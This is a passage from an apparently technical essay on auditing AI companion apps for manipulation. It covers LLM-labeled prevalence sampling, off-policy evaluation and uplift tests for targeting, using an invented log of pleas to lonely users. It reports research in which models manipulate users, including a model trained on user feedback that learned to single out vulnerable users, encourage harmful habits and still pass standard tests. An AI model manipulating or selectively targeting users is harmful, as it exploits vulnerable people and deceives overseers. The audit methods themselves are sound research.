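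*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined version that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system samples posts with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score from an existing safety model. It then weights each sampled post by the inverse of that probability, so a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. Every post has some chance of selection, even if its risk score is low. A language model labels the sample, and its labels are checked against human ones. Dobi and colleagues advise drawing the posts for that check by the same scheme, because error rates from a convenient set of examples can be wrong for the posts that people see. They also report that false alarms on Pinterest are mostly borderline material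 and rarely harmless. The same may be true of chat transcripts, in which case the false alarm rate partly depends on where the auditor drew the line between manipulative and acceptable conduct.

When manipulation is common and the classifier misses much of it, the count is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge for customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and, in one test, reported no defects. No formula can recover the true rate from that result. A company that reports no manipulation to a regulator should also report how many planted examples its classifier caught.

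All of these corrections treat the hand labels as the truth, which is optimistic for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tested their automated grader on clear examples labelled by experts, where 93% of its flags were right and it caught 94% of the cases. On a harder set of mostly borderline replies, two people without that expertise agreed with only 70% of its flags. When experts then labelled a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the grader was slight (0.15 on a scale like the one above), and their agreement with the lay labellers was no better than chance (−0.05). An auditor should publish the disputed examples alongside the rate so that readers can judge the definition.

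### Frequent cues and changed minds

If the labelling goes well, the auditor of the invented app can state how often it pleaded and with which users. That is a solid finding about the app's conduct, but it is not evidence that the pleas had an effect, because the log would contain the same pleas even if they had persuaded nobody to stay.

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are the best available test of whether auditors can use the frequency of manipulative language as a rough proxy for its effect, because they measured the two separately. *Propensity* was the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and casting doubt on other sources of information. *Efficacy* was the change in people's beliefs and behaviour compared with the group that read information cards.

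In the public policy studies, explicit instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but people's responses barely changed. Among participants who began neutral or already leaning toward the model's position, 56% moved substantially further toward it when the model had the instructions, and 55% when it had only the covert goal. With the cards, 47% did. The two versions of the model did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in this domain, which included signing a petition and donating money.

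Across all three domains, the two versions differed significantly in three of twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health. In those three comparisons, the version with explicit instructions changed more minds. The researchers validated their grader only for public policy and counted cues only there, so it is unclear whether more cues explain those differences.

The correlation with belief change also varied by cue. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of cues they tested. A model may well appeal to guilt because the person is resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked.

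One recent benchmark, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), appears to show the opposite. It had 13 models converse with a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios and found that the user resisted less as the model's manipulation score rose (a correlation of −0.89). But GPT-4o played the user and a version of GPT-4o graded the transcripts, so the correlation may partly reflect assumptions built into one model about how manipulated people talk. Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with a manipulative cue roughly doubled, to 64.5% with explicit instructions and 22.3% without.

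The companion-app results also show that how often a tactic appears in transcripts may not reflect its effect. Suggesting that the user was leaving too soon was the most common tactic. Hinting at something left unsaid was only the fourth most common and appeared less than half as often, but it was the most effective tactic in the experiment, producing more than three times as many further messages.

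Even the messages people send after a manipulative farewell are ambiguous. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in about three-quarters of them the person was repeating that they wanted to leave.

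## Estimating the effect of a policy from logs

The auditor can use off-policy evaluation to estimate the effect of the app's conduct. This means picking out the moments when the app happened to do what the target policy would have done, then correcting for how those moments differ from the rest.

### Reweighting the goodbyes

Take the policy of always pleading. The log holds 4,400 pleas, but 73% of them went to lonely users, who account for only 40% of all goodbyes. Fortunately, the auditor knows exactly how this mix came about. A lonely user had a 0.8 chance of receiving a plea, so each logged plea to a lonely user stands for 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 goodbyes from lonely users. Each plea to anyone else stands for 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Applying these weights to the people who stayed gives the share who would stay if the app always pleaded:

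(1,920 ÷ 0.8 + 180 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 10,000 = 33%

The same calculation with the neutral replies gives the share who would stay if it never pleaded:

(320 ÷ 0.2 + 480 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 10,000 = 22%

The difference equals the true average effect, 11 points. The logged data need no weights when estimating the deployed policy's results, because they are already a sample of what that policy does.

Statisticians call this *inverse propensity weighting*. Write x for the context, a for the action, y for the outcome, π for the target policy and π₀ for the logging policy. Each of the n logged decisions gets a weight w, and the estimate is an average of the weighted outcomes:

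w = π(a | x) ÷ π₀(a | x)

estimate = (1/n) Σ w y

An action that the target policy would never take has a weight of zero, so the neutral goodbyes dropped out of the first calculation.

The estimate is right on average only if overlap holds and the propensities are correct. The propensities are easiest to get right if the system recorded them when it made each choice, an ideal that *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls "perfect logging". The recorded context must also include everything that shaped both the reply and the user's response, which it often won't if the system adapts to its users. Finally, changing the policy must not change who says goodbye or in what state. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) points out that this condition fails when people adapt to the policy.

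Chance can also make the weights add up to the wrong total. Suppose that 1,300 of the other users happened to receive a plea instead of 1,200. The weights would then total 10,500, and if everyone who received a plea had stayed, the formula would put the share at an impossible 105%. The *self-normalised* form, which Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, proposed for learning from logs, divides by the total weight instead of by n:

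estimate = Σ w y ÷ Σ w

This keeps the estimate within the range of the outcomes and usually makes it less variable, but it introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

Self-normalising can hide a failure of overlap, though. Suppose again that the app had pleaded with every lonely user. The log would then contain neutral goodbyes only to users who weren't lonely, and the 480 of them who stayed would count as 600 after weighting. Plain weighting would estimate that 6% of users stay under the always-neutral policy. The self-normalised estimate would be 10%, which looks plausible but describes only the users who weren't lonely. The true share is 22%, so an auditor who trusted the 10% would estimate the app's effect at 20.6 points when it was really 8.6. Without overlap, the bias no longer vanishes in large logs (*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*,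 2024). The mean weight reveals the problem here, because it is 0.6 when it should be 1.

### Predicting the outcome as well

An auditor could instead fit a model that predicts the outcome from the context and the action, and average its predictions for the actions the target policy would take. Dudík and colleagues call this the *direct method*. In the example, the model can be a table of the four shares in the log, and the estimate for always pleading is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%. A real app has too many contexts for such a table, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and it may do so badly in the contexts that matter for the target policy. The direct method also produces an estimate where there is no overlap, but that estimate is an extrapolation.

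The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them. If m(x, a) is the predicted outcome and m(x, π) is the average prediction over the replies the target policy might give, then:

estimate = (1/n) Σ ( m(x, π) + w × (y − m(x, a)) )

Suppose the auditor's model is poor and predicts that half of all users stay after a plea, whether or not they are lonely. The starting estimate is then 50%. Among users who received a plea, 320 more lonely users stayed than the model predicted, and 420 fewer of the others did. The weighted sum of these errors is 320 × 1.25 − 420 × 5 = −1,700. Dividing by the 10,000 goodbyes gives a correction of −17 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 33%.

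The doubly robust estimate is also correct when the model is right but the propensities are wrong. Suppose the auditor wrongly believes that the app pleaded with every user with probability 0.5. Plain weighting would give 42%, but the doubly robust estimate is still 33%, because the model's prediction errors cancel out within each group and the wrong weights therefore don't change the result. If the model and the propensities are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 48%. The method protects against an error in either one but not in both, and a careless auditor can easily get both wrong.

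A good outcome model also makes the estimate more precise. In the example, plain weighting estimates the effect of pleading at 11 points, with a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points. The doubly robust estimator cuts the margin to 2.0 points, about as much as collecting 50% more goodbyes would. The auditor should fit the model on one part of the log and use it to predict outcomes in another, so that it can't have memorised them.

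The simplest model predicts the same number, β, for everybody. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) show in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that the best β is the covariance of w and wy divided by the variance of w, which is 16.8% for the policy of always pleading. They prove that in large logs this version is at least as accurate as self-normalised weighting, which behaves as if β were the target policy's own value (here 33%). They still consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small samples. The difference in accuracy matters most when the two policies are far apart. In the example it is small, with standard errors of 0.76 and 0.80 points respectively.

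| Method | What has to be right | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | The outcome model | The log lacks propensities, or the policies differ greatly |
| Plain weighting | The propensities | The log is large, the policies are close, and the company would dispute any outcome model |
| Self-normalised weighting | The propensities | The log is small |
| Weighting with a constant β | The propensities | The log is of moderate size and no good outcome model exists |
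| Doubly robust | Either the model or the propensities | The log has propensities and the outcome is fairly predictable |

These are rules of thumb. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found no consistent winner. Doubly robust methods did better when data were plentiful or the outcome model was badly wrong. Direct methods often beat them when data were scarce or the propensities had to be estimated. For an audit with logged propensities, a doubly robust estimate is a sensible main result, but the auditor should report the plain weighted estimate beside it. Plain weighting involves no modelling choices, so the company has less to dispute. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to look for a mistake.

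### How much of the log counts

A few heavily weighted goodbyes can dominate an estimate that nominally rests on thousands. The *effective sample size* measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

For the policy of always pleading, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to 35,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000² ÷ 35,000, or about 2,860. The estimate is roughly as precise as one based on 2,860 goodbyes under the target policy. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows a rule from the statistician Art Owen and rejects any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of the log's size.

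| Policy | Goodbyes with a weight above zero | Mean weight | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Share who stay (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 29% (± 0.9 points) |
| Always plead | 4,400 | 1 | 5 | 2,857 | 33% (± 1.6 points) |
| Always neutral | 5,600 | 1 | 5 | 3,636 | 22% (± 1.8 points) |

An auditor should publish all of these figures. The effective sample size isn't enough by itself because it ignores the outcomes. The always-neutral policy has the larger effective sample size but also the wider margin. The margins are calculated as if every goodbye were independent and the app's policy were fixed. A system that learns from its users would violate these assumptions. If 500 people produced the 10,000 goodbyes, the auditor should calculate the margin by resampling people, which would probably make it wider.

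An auditor can also check the weights on something the reply couldn't have changed, such as whether the user was lonely when saying goodbye. The whole log has 4,000 goodbyes from lonely users, and the 3,200 pleas sent to such users also represent 4,000 goodbyes when each is weighted by 1.25. The weighted pleas should also match the whole log on age, subscription status and time of day.

Analysts often cap large weights to stop a few decisions from dominating the estimate. Capping reduces variance but introduces bias, so the auditor should report the cap and show how the estimate changes without it. In the example, a cap of 2 would lower the estimated share who stay under constant pleading from 33% to 27.6%.

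Real logs can be much worse than the invented one. In the Criteo data, Lefortier and colleagues estimated click rates for single-product banners from more than 21 million logged ads. For the policy Criteo actually ran, the 99% margin was 0.13 clicks per 10,000 ads. For a policy of choosing products at random, it was 6.3, about fifty times as wide. Banners with more products have many more possible combinations, so each combination is less likely. With six products, the largest inverse propensity exceeded 10¹⁵.

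The error margins also became unreliable. For two-product banners under the random policy, the true mean weight is 1, but the estimate was 0.93, with a 99% interval that ended at 0.98. Very large weights are so rare that a log usually contains too few of them. The average is then too low, and there is no way to tell from the data by how much. Lefortier and colleagues restricted their benchmark to single-product banners for this reason.

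### From one goodbye to thirty

All of this concerns single goodbyes, whereas a harm such as dependence builds up over many. The auditor might want to know whether a lonely user would still open the app every evening after thirty neutral goodbyes. The weight for a sequence is the product of the weights at each step:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

These products grow very quickly. With two equally likely replies per turn, only one conversation in 2²⁰, or about a million, matches a given plan for 20 turns. In the invented app, a lonely user has a one-in-five chance of a neutral reply at each goodbye, so the chance of thirty in a row is about one in 10²¹. Overlap holds at every step, but in practice no log will contain such a user. Among the other users, about one in 800 would receive thirty neutral replies in a row, so a large company's log could provide some evidence about this group.

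An auditor can reduce the problem by using only the weights up to the moment of the outcome. Whether someone stays after the third goodbye can depend on the first three replies but not on the 27 that follow, so the largest weight is 5³ = 125. Voloshin and colleagues found that a self-normalised version of this "per-decision" weighting tended to be the best of the four weighting methods they tried.

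It also helps to choose a target policy closer to the deployed one. For an app that pleads with lonely users 70% of the time instead of 80%, each weight is either 0.875 or 1.5, and the effective sample size after thirty goodbyes is still about a sixth of the number of users. The distance between policies can matter more than the length of the sequence. In one comparison by Voloshin and colleagues, longer sequences made estimates ten times less accurate, while an equivalent increase in the distance between policies made them a hundred times less accurate. But a regulator is likely to ask about a larger change, and extending the estimate to an app that never pleads requires a further assumption.

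The problem is far worse for free text. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reply's probability is the product of the token probabilities. Suppose the target model differs so little from the deployed one that each token raises the average squared weight by only about 1%, a factor of e^0.01. Over 2,000 tokens, the average squared weight grows by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The effective sample size is roughly the number of logged replies divided by that factor, so a log of nearly half a billion replies would have an effective sample size of about one.

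In practice, almost every weight in such a log would be close to zero. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the doubly robust estimator also fails in this case. Its correction term is nearly zero, so it returns the outcome model's predictions, including their errors. The rare large weights also give it high variance.

### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to weight decisions and ignore wording. If the auditor labels each reply as a plea or a neutral goodbye, a single weight of 1.25 or 5 replaces the product of 2,000 token ratios. The estimate then covers only pleas as this app writes them, so it would not apply to a new version that used other tactics.

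Coarse labels also need their own propensities, because a language model doesn't calculate the probability of "a plea". An auditor with access to the model could estimate this probability by running the model 200 times on the same stored context and counting the pleas. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, use this kind of replay to regenerate language model outputs, along with a small randomised experiment that supplies unbiased scores. Replay is valid only if the stored context includes everything the model received. An auditor without access to the model has to train a classifier to predict the label from the context, and any error in the classifier's probabilities carries over into the weights.

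*Marginal weights* avoid the long product by comparing how often each policy brings users into a given state, rather than how likely each policy is to produce a whole history. Voloshin and colleagues found that such a method did much better than ordinary weighting on very long sequences, but was harder to tune when the states were complex images.

This method assumes that the state summarises everything relevant about the past. If only the last two replies matter, an auditor can learn about neutral goodbyes from the 4% of cases in which a lonely user has just had two neutral goodbyes in a row. But that assumption rules out the slow build-up of guilt or attachment that the auditor was trying to detect. If the state has to include the number of pleas in the past month, the auditor again needs data on lonely users with thirty goodbyes and no pleas, which the log does not contain.

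A third option is to simulate users. The auditor fits a model that predicts what a user does next, runs the target policy with this simulated user, and records the results. Small errors accumulate over a long conversation, and this was among the weaker direct methods in Voloshin and colleagues' comparison. *Fitted Q evaluation* did better, and was the best direct method when data were limited. It predicts the total future outcome from each state under the target policy, without a simulation. In Enduro, a long racing game with rare rewards, no direct method convincingly beat a plain average of the logged results. Harms that appear only after months of use pose a similar problem, and human users are less predictable than the game.

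Finally, *likelihood-free* methods don't use the probabilities of replies. OTROPE takes human-judged replies from an old model and unjudged replies from a new one. It converts each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives more weight to old replies that resemble the new ones, using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Language models predict how people would judge the new replies, and OTROPE corrects those predictions using the models' weighted errors on the old replies.

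This works only if replies with similar embeddings have similar prediction errors, which may not be true for manipulation. "I'll be sad if you go" and "I won't be sad if you go" can have similar embeddings because they share wording and topic, even though they mean opposite things.

### Trials on language models

Research on language models has mostly tested these methods without live users. An early paper, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), adapted the direct, weighted and doubly robust estimators to predict how much people would like one model's responses, using rankings of another model's responses. Its weighting methods calculate probabilities over a fixed list of candidate responses, with seven per query in the main simulations. Jin and Syrgkanis tested their estimators on partly synthetic data and on stored outputs for summarisation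 and coding. Their theory covers only a single exchange, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden traits can affect what the model says next.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) addressed longer sequences by training a model of the environment on one agent's logs and letting a different agent act inside it. Their model generates each observation as a whole, which avoids the errors that build up when a simulator writes token by token. They tested it on four benchmarks that include answering questions, shopping on a simulated website and doing chores in a text game. Weighting whole trajectories instead would have produced weights spanning 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

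The method ranked the agents well. Its average rank correlation with their true performance was 0.82, compared with −0.61 for plain weighting and −0.15 for a doubly robust estimator. But five of the six tests used only five policies each, made by mixing an agent's actions with different proportions of random ones, and one 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Liu and colleagues note that a good ranking doesn't imply accurate values. An auditor needs accurate values to tell whether the app's effect is 7 points or 2. A person at the end of a bad day is also likely to be harder to model than a shopping website.

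Xiang and colleagues published OTROPE in September 2026 and tested it on two existing collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They used it to estimate how often people preferred one model's replies to its rivals'. With GPT-4 as the target on Chatbot Arena, OTROPE's average error was 3 or 5 percentage points, depending on how it combined its language-model judges. The doubly robust estimator was off by 13 or 9 points, and plain weighting by 41. On RewardBench 2, OTROPE's errors were between 7 and 10 points.

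These are clear improvements, but they are about as large as the 7-point effect in the invented example. The preferences came from people who judged replies without using a system under study, and judging a reply is different from being changed by it. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

The one trial with logs from real use is a pilot of a health coach built on the language model Qwen3, reported in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, October 2025). Seven students used the coach over several days, producing 23 sessions, 350 turns and 280 ratings. Ozolcer and Bae labeled the coach's behavior coarsely, by whether it searched the web, ran code, sent an email or used no tool, and by whether its reply was concise or detailed. They then compared policies such as always using a tool and never using one.

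The researchers had no logged propensities, so they estimated them with classifiers. For the choice of tool, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size matters because the auditor divides by the estimated propensity. A decision with a true propensity of 0.36 and an estimated one of 0.20 gets nearly twice the weight it should. The researchers capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, and calculated their intervals by resampling whole sessions.

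Always using a tool had the highest overall score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one, but the intervals overlap. The ranking depended on how the researchers combined the outcomes. The overall score weighted user ratings, tool success and engagement differently for people with high and low health literacy. On the unweighted sum of tool success and engagement, always using a tool came last of the four policies. An auditor who had not fixed the estimand beforehand could have reported either result.

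Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value", so the pilot provides little evidence about how months of coaching would affect anyone. They also divided the seven students into four groups by health literacy and confidence in their own abilities, which left at least one group with a single member. Always using a tool appeared to help some groups and to lower satisfaction sharply among students with low health literacy and high confidence.

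## Finding out which users are moved, and whether they are targeted

The health-coach pilot was far too small to show which students the coach helped, but an auditor looking for manipulation faces the same kind of question. A system with a small average effect may strongly affect a few people, and it may treat those people differently. The effects of 20 points for lonely users and 5 for the others in the invented log are examples of what marketers call *uplift*: the difference an action makes to the outcome of a given kind of user, compared with a stated alternative. If x is what the log records about a user, and Y is whether the user would stay after a given reply, then:

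uplift(x) = E[Y(plea) − Y(neutral) | x]

### Uplift and the chance of staying

Suppose the app also had some devoted users, 90% of whom stayed no matter what it replied. A model that predicts who will stay would rank them first, but an uplift model would rank them last because a plea doesn't affect whether they stay.

Confusing the customers who are most likely to buy with those whom a mailing persuades can be expensive. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) describes a US Bank mailshot to existing customers. The 30% whom a conventional model ranked as most likely to buy produced almost no extra sales, because they would have bought anyway. An uplift model picked a different 30%, who produced 90% of the extra sales the bank would have gained by writing to everyone. Medical researchers developed similar methods to find out which patients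 a treatment helps. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling* (2020) treats the two literatures as one.

Targeting the people who seem to need help most can also be ineffective. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two randomised trials with over 53,000 college students in New York, some of whom received reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 in 2018. Targeting the students least likely to apply would have done very poorly, because the reminders worked better on students who were already fairly likely to apply.

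Ranking users by uplift, meaning how much a treatment changes each user's behaviour, would show that a company seeks out the easily moved, but ranking them by their risk of leaving does not. *Uplift Modeling*, a tutorial from Booking.com (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023), describes how online platforms use uplift models to pick the treatment for each user that maximises a business metric. If the maker of a companion app has built such a model for when users say goodbye, the auditor should ask for it.

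### Three ways to estimate it

Like off-policy evaluation, all three methods below need overlap and a complete record of the context.

The *two-model approach* fits one model to the users who received a plea and another to those who received a neutral goodbye, then subtracts the predictions. In the example, this gives 60 − 40 = 20 points for lonely users and 15 − 10 = 5 for the others. Radcliffe and Surry found that this approach rarely works well on real marketing data. Each model is fitted to predict the outcome rather than the difference between the two conditions. If 1% of customers buy without a letter and 1.1% with one, both models will mostly pick up the traits that predict who buys, and may leave out those that determine who responds to the letter.

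Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, proposed the *X-learner*, which adds two steps:

1. Fit the same two models.
2. Use them to fill in each user's missing outcome. A lonely user who stayed after a plea scores 100% − 40% = +60 points, since the model gives a 40% chance of staying after a neutral reply. One who left scores −40. For users who received a neutral reply, subtract what they did from the prediction for a plea.
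3. Fit a model that predicts these scores from the users' traits, separately for the plea group and the neutral group. Then average the two models' predictions, usually giving the neutral group's model a weight equal to the probability of a plea.

Of the 3,200 lonely users who received a plea, 60% score +60 and 40% score −40, so the average is again 20. The extra work helps when one group is much larger than the other, for example because an app seldom sends pleas. A simple model of the effect can then use a detailed model of the larger group's behaviour.

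A *causal forest* searches for the relevant groups itself. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, give this procedure:

1. Draw a random part of the log and divide it in half.
2. Use one half to grow a tree, which repeatedly splits users by a recorded trait such as age. Choose the splits that make the estimated effects differ most between the resulting groups.
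3. Use the other half to estimate the effect in each final group, by subtracting the share who stayed after a neutral reply from the share who stayed after a plea.
4. Grow many such trees (Athey and colleagues used 3,000) and average their estimates for each kind of user.

Wager and Athey call these trees "honest" because each tree uses a user's outcome either to choose the groups or to measure the effect within them, but not both. Under further conditions, the forest also provides valid confidence intervals for large samples. The subtraction in step 3 is valid only if the app chose its replies almost at random within each final group. If a group mixed lonely users with others, the comparison would be confounded in the same way as the naive one, so an auditor with logged propensities should use them as weights.

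Künzel and colleagues found no method that was best in all their simulations. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026), a single model that treated the marketing action as one more input beat a causal forest, but the single model was trained on 11.2 million records and the forest on about 280,000.

### Checking the ranking

Nobody can compare a predicted uplift with a user's true one, but an auditor can check whether users with high predictions respond more as a group. The usual method is to rank users by predicted uplift and estimate how many extra people would stay if the app pleaded only with the top 20%, the top 40% and so on. For a perfect ranking by loneliness, the example gives these figures, in percentage points of all users:

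| Share who receive a plea | Extra stays, highest uplift first | Extra stays, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 44% | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 11.0 |

Plotting the middle column gives an *uplift curve*. The related *Qini curve* has nearly the same shape when the treatment was random, according to *We Have It Covered* (2025). The area between the curve and the line for random choice measures how good the ranking is.

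If the curve falls towards the right, the treatment backfires on some people. Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007) describes a US mobile operator whose campaign to retain customers raised the share who left from 9% to 10%. An uplift model identified a group, 30% of customers, whom the campaign made more likely to stay. Contacting only them would have reduced overall losses by one percentage point. The consultancy suggests that a call from the operator prompts some dissatisfied customers to leave who would otherwise not have got round to it.

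An auditor should draw the curve from data not used to build the model. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of a national blood-pressure programme, selects models on held-out portions of its training data and makes the final comparison on a separate test set. Yes-or-no outcomes are also safer than minutes of use, which can include extreme values. *UpliftBench* (2026) gives a 12-case example in which one very large outcome caused the Qini measure to rank a nearly random model above a nearly correct one, and deleting that case reversed the order.

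### Why individual effects stay unknown

A plea can make a user stay who would have left (+100), make a user leave who would have stayed (−100), or change nothing (0), so the X-learner's score of +60 can't be any one user's actual effect. Each user gets only one reply at a given goodbye, so the log can't show which of the three occurred. Even a precise estimate of 20 points for lonely users is an average that may combine all three effects.

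Nor can the log show whether an average effect of zero means that nobody moved or that equal numbers moved in opposite directions. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the share who are worse off is identifiable only in degenerate cases, and derives the tightest possible bounds on it. For the companion app, the share whom a plea drives away lies between these limits:

lowest = average of max(0, −uplift(x))

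highest = average of min(share who stay after a neutral reply, share who leave after a plea)

Adding the uplift to each limit gives the share whom the plea keeps.

| Users | Kept by a plea | Driven away by a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 20% to 60% | 0% to 40% |
| Other | 5% to 15% | 0% to 10% |
| All | 11% to 33% | 0% to 22% |

Every lonely user's choice might thus depend on the reply, with 60% staying only because of the plea and 40% leaving only because of it. Collecting data on more goodbyes would not narrow these ranges. An auditor who assumed that pleas never drive anyone away could report exactly 11%, but the mobile operator's experience makes that assumption risky.

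Recording more about users can narrow the ranges. The loneliness field doesn't help here, but it would if the plea moved lonely users and other users in opposite directions. Suppose another app had the same mix of users, and its plea raised the share who stay by 15 points among lonely users and lowered it by 10 points among the others. The average effect would be zero, but the auditor would know that the plea caused at least 6% of all users to stay and at least 6% to leave.

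These limits matter if a single user brings a complaint. Of the lonely users who stayed after a plea, at least a third (20 of every 60), and possibly all, stayed because of it. An auditor cannot tell from the log whether the plea is why the complainant stayed.

### A test for targeting

The auditor can still test whether the app pleads more with the kinds of people who are easier to move. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) compares a rule for choosing whom to treat with one that treats the same proportion of people at random. The difference shows how much the rule gains from using information about individuals. The paper defines this difference for rules that involve no chance, but the same comparison works for the app's probabilities of pleading.

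Under the random rule, the companion app would plead at 44% of goodbyes and keep 26.8% of users, compared with 29% under the deployed policy. The 2.2-point difference is the effect of targeting. With plain propensity weighting, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The statistic is also the covariance between the probability of a plea and the uplift:

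targeting effect = E[π₀(plea | x) × uplift(x)] − E[π₀(plea | x)] × E[uplift(x)]

In the example, this is 7 − 0.44 × 11, or 2.2 points. It is positive if the app sends more pleas to people who are easier to move and negative if it sends them fewer. It is zero if everyone is equally easy to move, even if some people get more pleas than others.

With the same number of pleas, the best possible targeting by loneliness would gain 3.4 points over random choice. The app's targeting achieves about two-thirds of that gain and accounts for about 31% of the app's 7-point effect. An auditor working under the AI Act should also report the 20-point uplift for lonely users, since they are the targeted group.

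A positive result doesn't show that anyone intended the targeting. An app that pleaded with users mainly late at night would produce a positive result if lonely people tended to be awake then. Training can also produce targeting that no designer asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on feedback from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage those habits, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were the same as before training.

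Averaging over all users would hide such conduct almost as well as those tests did. If a tactic moved 2% of users by 20 points and the system never tried it on the rest, the average effect would be 0.4 points, nearly all of it due to targeting. But if the system also used the tactic on those 2% every time, the log would lack overlap and the auditor could not estimate the effect.

### Helpful systems also target

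A company could reply that any good service concentrates on the people who respond to it. The financial-aid reminders illustrate this. Athey and colleagues estimate that in one year, reminding a well-chosen half of the students would have achieved about 75% of the 6.4-point benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half. The difference is a targeting effect of about 1.6 points, which is not far below the companion app's 2.2, yet few people would call it exploitation.

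Whether targeting is useful personalisation or exploitation depends mainly on the outcome. A student who renews an application may receive money for college. When a lonely user stays for ten more minutes, the company gains usage from someone who has just said they want to leave. The auditor should therefore calculate the targeting effect for both the company's gain and the user's wellbeing, measured by outcomes such as sleep or how the user later feels about the evening. Targeting that improves both looks like useful personalisation, while targeting that increases usage but leaves the targeted users worse off can fairly be called exploitation.

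Companies often record only the first kind of outcome, and the system's account of what is good for the user is a poor substitute for the second. When Williams and colleagues let their model reason before replying, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

A good outcome doesn't excuse every method. The reminders to students were designed to trigger loss aversion, which is a form of pressure, but the first text told students who was writing, promised help, and explained how to stop the messages. The companion app doesn't tell users that it pleads more with lonely people, which is a separate reason to call its influence manipulative.

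### False discoveries

The invented log includes only one trait, loneliness, but a real log may contain hundreds, and an auditor who tests enough of them will find some group that appears easy to move. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* simulated trials with three traits that did not change the treatment's effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about 14% of the trials produced at least one false finding. With 40 independent traits, the chance of at least one would be 87%.

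ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 heart-attack patients, is the classic warning about subgroup analysis. Within a month, 804 patients on aspirin had died, compared with 1,016 on placebo. *Current misconception 3*, an article on subgroups in medical trials, reports that when researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared useless for those born under Libra or Gemini (150 deaths on aspirin, 147 on placebo) and appeared to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

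The Libra result shows that splitting users into subgroups can also hide a real effect. A company could exploit this by making the groups so small that none shows a significant effect of pleading. Testing the difference between groups directly is better. In the example, the uplift is 15 points higher for lonely users than for others, with a margin of error of 4.4 points.

Clinical trial protocols must name the subgroups in advance. An auditor can do the same by publishing the groups, outcome and comparison policy before opening the log. Wager and Athey point out that naming groups in advance makes it hard to discover strong effects that nobody expected. As a compromise, the auditor can search one half of the log freely, write down the group that stands out, and test only that group in the other half. The split should be by person, so that the same user's goodbyes don't appear in both halves.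 Imai and Li show how to repeat such splits so that all the data contribute, and how to include the extra uncertainty from splitting.

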